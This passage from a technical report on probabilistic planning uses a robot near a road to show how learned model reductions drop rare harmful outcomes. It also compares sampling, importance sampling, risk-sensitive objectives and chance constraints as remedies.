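Suppose the training sidewalk runs through a park, where a slide onto the grass costs 5. If the model keeps only the slide outcome for going fast and only the no-slide outcome for going slowly, the planner compares a cost of 6 for going fast with 3 for going slowly. It goes slowly, at a true cost of 3.001 per stretch. If the model drops the slide for both speeds, the planner goes fast, at a true cost of 1.005. Dropping the slide is the right choice for the park, but the designer learns nothing from it about the road. Ranking success before cost makes no difference here because every run succeeds.

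A designer can include known dangers in the training problem, but this again requires listing them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein planned a classifier to separate harmful side effects from harmless ones, which they considered critical for identifying risks automatically. Such a classifier would also need examples of the harm.

### What samples reveal

GREEDY-LEARN doesn't depend on samples. It calculates each model's cost exactly from the true probabilities, so even a one-in-a-million outcome contributes its full share.

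LEARNING-DET estimates success rates and costs from simulated runs, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's selector used thirty samples. The table shows how likely thirty independent samples are to miss an event, and how many samples are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

| Probability per sample | Chance that 30 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
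| 0.1 | 4% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 74% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 97% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the program can detect an event only if it happens in a sample. They may be too pessimistic for the selector, which solves small problems built from random walks and checks one step ahead for signs of danger. If the selector reads the possible outcomes from the model, a walk only has to pass the place where the robot could slide. But a walk of limited length can still miss a dangerous place far from its start.

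For LEARNING-DET, missing the event can reverse the ranking. Suppose it compares two determinizations, one that makes the robot go fast and one that makes it go slowly, and counts a slide as a failure. With 100 simulated runs of each, there is a 90 percent chance that the fast robot never slides. If it never slides, it wins, because the slow robot can at best match its success rate and takes longer. With 3,000 runs of each, the chance that the fast robot never slides falls to 5 percent.

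A larger search makes such luck more likely. If 20 of the candidate determinizations have low costs but each fails once in 1,000 runs on average, and the method simulates each one 3,000 times, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one shows no failures. That candidate would beat a safer one with a higher cost.

Another weakness is that the selector uses the full model only where the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at least 0.25. If the chance of sliding is 0.1 at each step, the chance of at least one slide passes 0.25 only after three steps. At 0.02 per step it takes fifteen steps, and at 0.001 it takes 288. On a sidewalk with fewer steps, the selector would keep only the most likely outcome even if its estimate were perfect. A person can lower the threshold, but the same threshold applies to every unsafe state, so one low enough for a busy road also applies to a quiet driveway.

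### Making rare events happen more often

Importance sampling is the standard way to study events that ordinary simulation almost never produces. The program simulates a modified problem in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the probability of an event $A$ from $N$ runs:

$$\hat{p}(A) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in A\}\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

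Here $x_i$ is the $i$th run, $p(x_i)$ is its probability in the original problem and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the modified one. The term $\mathbf{1}\{x_i \in A\}$ is 1 if the event happens in that run and 0 otherwise.

For the robot, a program could raise the probability of a slide in simulation from 0.001 to 0.5. Each slide then has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. Thirty runs would produce about 15 slides and an estimate of $15 \cdot 0.002/30 = 0.001$, with a typical error of about 18 percent. Ordinary simulation would need about 30,000 runs for the same precision.

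According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), such methods have received significant attention in autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended them to much rarer events by training modified language models to produce specified rare outputs more often. For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included.

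Learned selection depends on samples that reveal the harm, and rare-event sampling can supply them. A planner already has the outcome probabilities needed to compute the weights, but someone must specify the event beforehand. Yang and colleagues define each event with a yes-or-no test and guide the search with a separate signal that indicates how to make the event more likely. They also warn that the weights multiply over a long run, so small changes at each step can make the estimate unstable.

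The modified problem may also make only one form of the event common. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) notes that some adaptive methods become unstable when they concentrate on a small part of the rare-event region. If the robot can end up in the road by sliding or by swerving around a dog, a program that makes only slides more common will probably still miss the swerves.

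### An outcome has to change a decision

Even if the cost, the training problem and the estimates are all correct, keeping the harmful outcome may not improve a model's score. Both learning methods score a model by the behavior it produces, so keeping an outcome can improve the score only if dropping it would change which action the agent chooses.

For a single stretch beside the road, with a slide cost of 10,000, $k = 0$ and $l = 1$, the full model gives a cost of 11 for going fast and 5 for going slowly. GREEDY-LEARN can delete the slide outcome for going slowly, because that lowers the cost of going slowly to 3 and the robot still goes slowly. It can't delete the slide outcome for going fast, because the robot would then go fast and the true cost would rise from 5 to 11. It deletes the "no slide" outcome for going fast instead.

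The resulting choice of speed is the best possible, but the model includes the slide only for the action the robot avoids, not for the one it takes. If the robot does slide, which happens once in 5,000 trips, it has no plan. Expected cost does not include this loss unless being without a plan is assigned its own cost.

A longer trip can remove the slide altogether. Suppose the robot first crosses 200 stretches of park, where a slide costs 5, and then one stretch beside the road, where it costs 10,000. Both places have the same primary outcomes. The other two determinizations make the robot behave as in the first row.

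| Model | Behavior | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| "No slide" for both speeds | fast everywhere | 212 |
| "Slide" for fast, "no slide" for slow | slow everywhere | 605 |
| Full model | fast in the park, slow beside the road | 206 |

GREEDY-LEARN would delete the slide for going slowly without raising the cost, then delete it for going fast, because that raises the cost much less than the alternative. The final cost is only 2.9 percent above the optimum, which is within Pineda and Zilberstein's tolerance even on the stricter reading, but the robot is now five times as likely to slide into the road. By contrast, if only a slide into the road counted as a failure, LEARNING-DET with exact success rates would choose the second row and almost triple the cost of the trip to avoid 8 slides in every 10,000 trips.

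GREEDY-LEARN's dead-end check does not protect the slide into the road either, because it protects only the outcomes that the agent needs to reach the goal.

### Remedies that do not rely on the score

Raising the exception bound lets the planner account for a harmful outcome that isn't primary. With $k = 1$, it weighs the slide at its true probability until an exception occurs, so the robot goes fast in the park and normally slows down beside the road. The planner still ignores the slide once ordinary exceptions have used up the allowance. Under Pineda and Zilberstein's basic replanning rule, if each step has a probability $q$ of an exception, a fraction $q/(k+q)$ of actions come from the part of the plan that ignores exceptions. For $q = 0.1$, this is one action in 11 with $k = 1$ and one in 31 with $k = 3$.

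Raising $k$ therefore makes the premise about the score true, provided that the designer knows how many exceptions can combine to cause harm and the full model includes that harm and its cost.

Using the full model wherever a person has flagged danger is a more selective way to fix the same premise. The planner would have a complete description of the roadside stretch, including what to do after a slide, and could use a simple model in the park. This requires features that identify the road and a threshold below 0.25, because a single stretch with a slide probability of 0.001 would not reach 0.25.

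Cost adjustment corrects the premise about the score, but it also removes the slide. Beside the road, the planner would compare 11 with 5 and go slowly. In the park, it would compare 1.005 with 3.001 and go fast.

The learned version from Saisubramanian and colleagues works only if the sample problems contain the danger and some feature distinguishes it. Without such a feature, the learned costs are averages over all 201 stretches, about 1.05 for going fast and 3.01 for going slowly. The many harmless stretches outweigh the dangerous one in these averages, so the robot goes fast everywhere.

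### From one problem to larger ones

Rare harm makes it harder to transfer learned selection from small problems to large ones, because it seldom occurs on short trips. Suppose each stretch has a 0.001 chance of a slide and the training problem has five stretches. Over 100 simulated trips, the robot covers 500 stretches and has a 61 percent chance of never sliding. If the real problem has 500 stretches, a single trip carries as much risk as all of training, and 39 percent of trips include at least one slide.

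The closest evidence on this premise comes from Exploding Blocksworld, where the learned determinization kept the explosion with probability 0.4 but dropped the one with probability 0.1. Planning with it then failed completely on seven of the ten problems. Pineda and Zilberstein don't report what caused the failures, so it is unclear whether dropping the rarer explosion was the reason.

Allowing exceptions improved the results on these problems, which suggests that a higher $k$ can partly compensate for labels that transfer badly. Other remedies can also transfer badly, because learned cost adjustments depend on sample problems that resemble the later ones, and a person's list of dangerous features may omit a danger that first appears in a larger problem.

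### Objectives that give rare harm more weight

A small chance of disaster can have the same expected cost as a frequent nuisance. Risk-sensitive planning replaces this average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One common measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) describes as an expectation over a fraction of the worst outcomes.

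Let $\tau$ be that fraction. If an action costs $c$ and causes harm of size $H$ with a probability $p$ no greater than $\tau$, its CVaR is

$$c + \frac{p}{\tau} H.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, the harm counts twenty times as much as in the expected cost. For the robot with a slide cost capped at 500, going fast now scores $1 + 0.02 \cdot 500 = 11$ and going slowly scores $3 + 0.004 \cdot 500 = 5$, so the robot goes slowly despite the cap. The expected cost gives the same scores when a slide costs 10,000.

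Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, tested two planners that use this measure. Both planners simulate many possible futures and store the distribution of results for each action instead of only the average. In one test, a short route across a grid ran along a cliff, and wind blew the agent over the edge with probability 0.02 in each windy cell. Three planners that used averages fell about 8 times in 200 runs, while neither new planner fell.

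The results were less consistent on a road network where a stretch of highway could cost 1, 2 or 10. The planners that used averages met the worst highway cost about 3 times in 200 runs. One of the new planners never did, but the other met it just as often as the planners that used averages.

A risk-sensitive objective can make the premises about cost and score hold, but not the ones about training problems and samples. Trinh and colleagues used between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations per planning problem, which is plenty for an event with probability 0.02 but too few for a one-in-a-million event. A determinization gives each action only one result, so the worst 5 percent of outcomes is the same as the average. The learning method would therefore have to apply the risk measure when it compares reduced models in the full problem. With thirty simulated runs, the worst 5 percent would be only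 one and a half runs.

The designer must also choose $\tau$ and decide what the measure applies to. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs* notes that it is unclear how to interpret the result of applying many such measures one after another. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to the cost of each step, which lets existing planners account for risk without changes to their algorithms. The paper cautions that this can underestimate the risk of a whole course of events when costs at different steps are strongly related.

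In *Probabilistic Planning with Risk-Sensitive Criterion*, Hou (2017) instead maximizes the probability that the total cost stays within a fixed limit. With a limit of 100, the robot succeeds with probability 0.999 if it goes fast and 0.9998 if it goes slowly, so it goes slowly however large the penalty for a slide. With a limit of 2, it has to go fast, because going slowly always costs at least 3. Under this objective, the designer doesn't need to assign an exact cost to a disaster but does have to choose a sensible limit. The planner also has to track the cost so far, which adds states much as the exception counter does.

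### The nearest published test

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. A robot must cross a simulated warehouse that includes a zone where people pick goods. On each move, the robot slips sideways with probability 0.1. Entering the zone has a 0.14 probability of causing contact with a person or obstacle, which ends the trip and carries a penalty of 80. The robot knows the map but must learn the cost of crossing each part of it.

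One planner assumes that every move goes as intended and finds the lowest-cost route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths. A second planner makes the same assumption but uses cost adjustment to correct the cost of each move. It starts with a rough estimate of the values, so it doesn't have to solve the full problem first. Three times before each trip, it corrects the costs, runs Dijkstra's algorithm and uses the result to improve the estimate.

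| Planner | Contacts over 800 trips | Final contact rate | Planning operations per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended outcomes, ordinary costs | 219.4 | 27.3% | 772 |
| Intended outcomes, corrected costs | 12.7 | 1.6% | 15,084 |
| Value iteration with true probabilities | 12.7 | 1.6% | 164,801 |

The correction removed almost all the avoidable contacts with about a tenth of the work of value iteration. It also reduced contacts in two of three further domains, from 57.2 to 25.1 over 400 trips in a grid with hazards and from 83.9 to none in a drone surveillance problem. The third domain had no crash state.

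Arief and colleagues see an advantage in leaving crashes out of the simplified map, because the planner then can't choose a route that runs through one. In an early version of their study, value iteration produced routes to the crash state because that state seemed to have no further costs. They fixed this by giving every method the crash penalty in advance.

These results support cost adjustment, but they don't show that a learning method would keep the right outcomes, because the planner always keeps the intended one. The harm also wasn't rare, since the uncorrected planner ended more than a quarter of its trips in a contact. Finally, the correction requires knowing the slip probability, the map and the penalty in advance.

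The same study tested a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of harm. For the robot beside the road, a limit of 0.0005 per stretch would rule out going fast whatever the cost of a slide. In the warehouse, the planner adds a penalty of $-\lambda \log(1 - \hat{p})$ to each move, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed contact rate for that move. It raises $\lambda$ after a trip with a contact and lowers it after a trip without one. As the limit fell from 0.30 to 0.02, the average contact rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011 and the cost of a trip rose from 22.41 to 33.99.

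A chance constraint removes the need to set a penalty for harm because it uses an acceptable probability instead. In these tests the planner met the limit only on average, and Arief and colleagues note that individual cases could exceed it. The planner also learned the contact rates from its own contacts. If a move caused contact with probability 0.001, the robot would make that move about 1,000 times on average before a collision revealed the danger.
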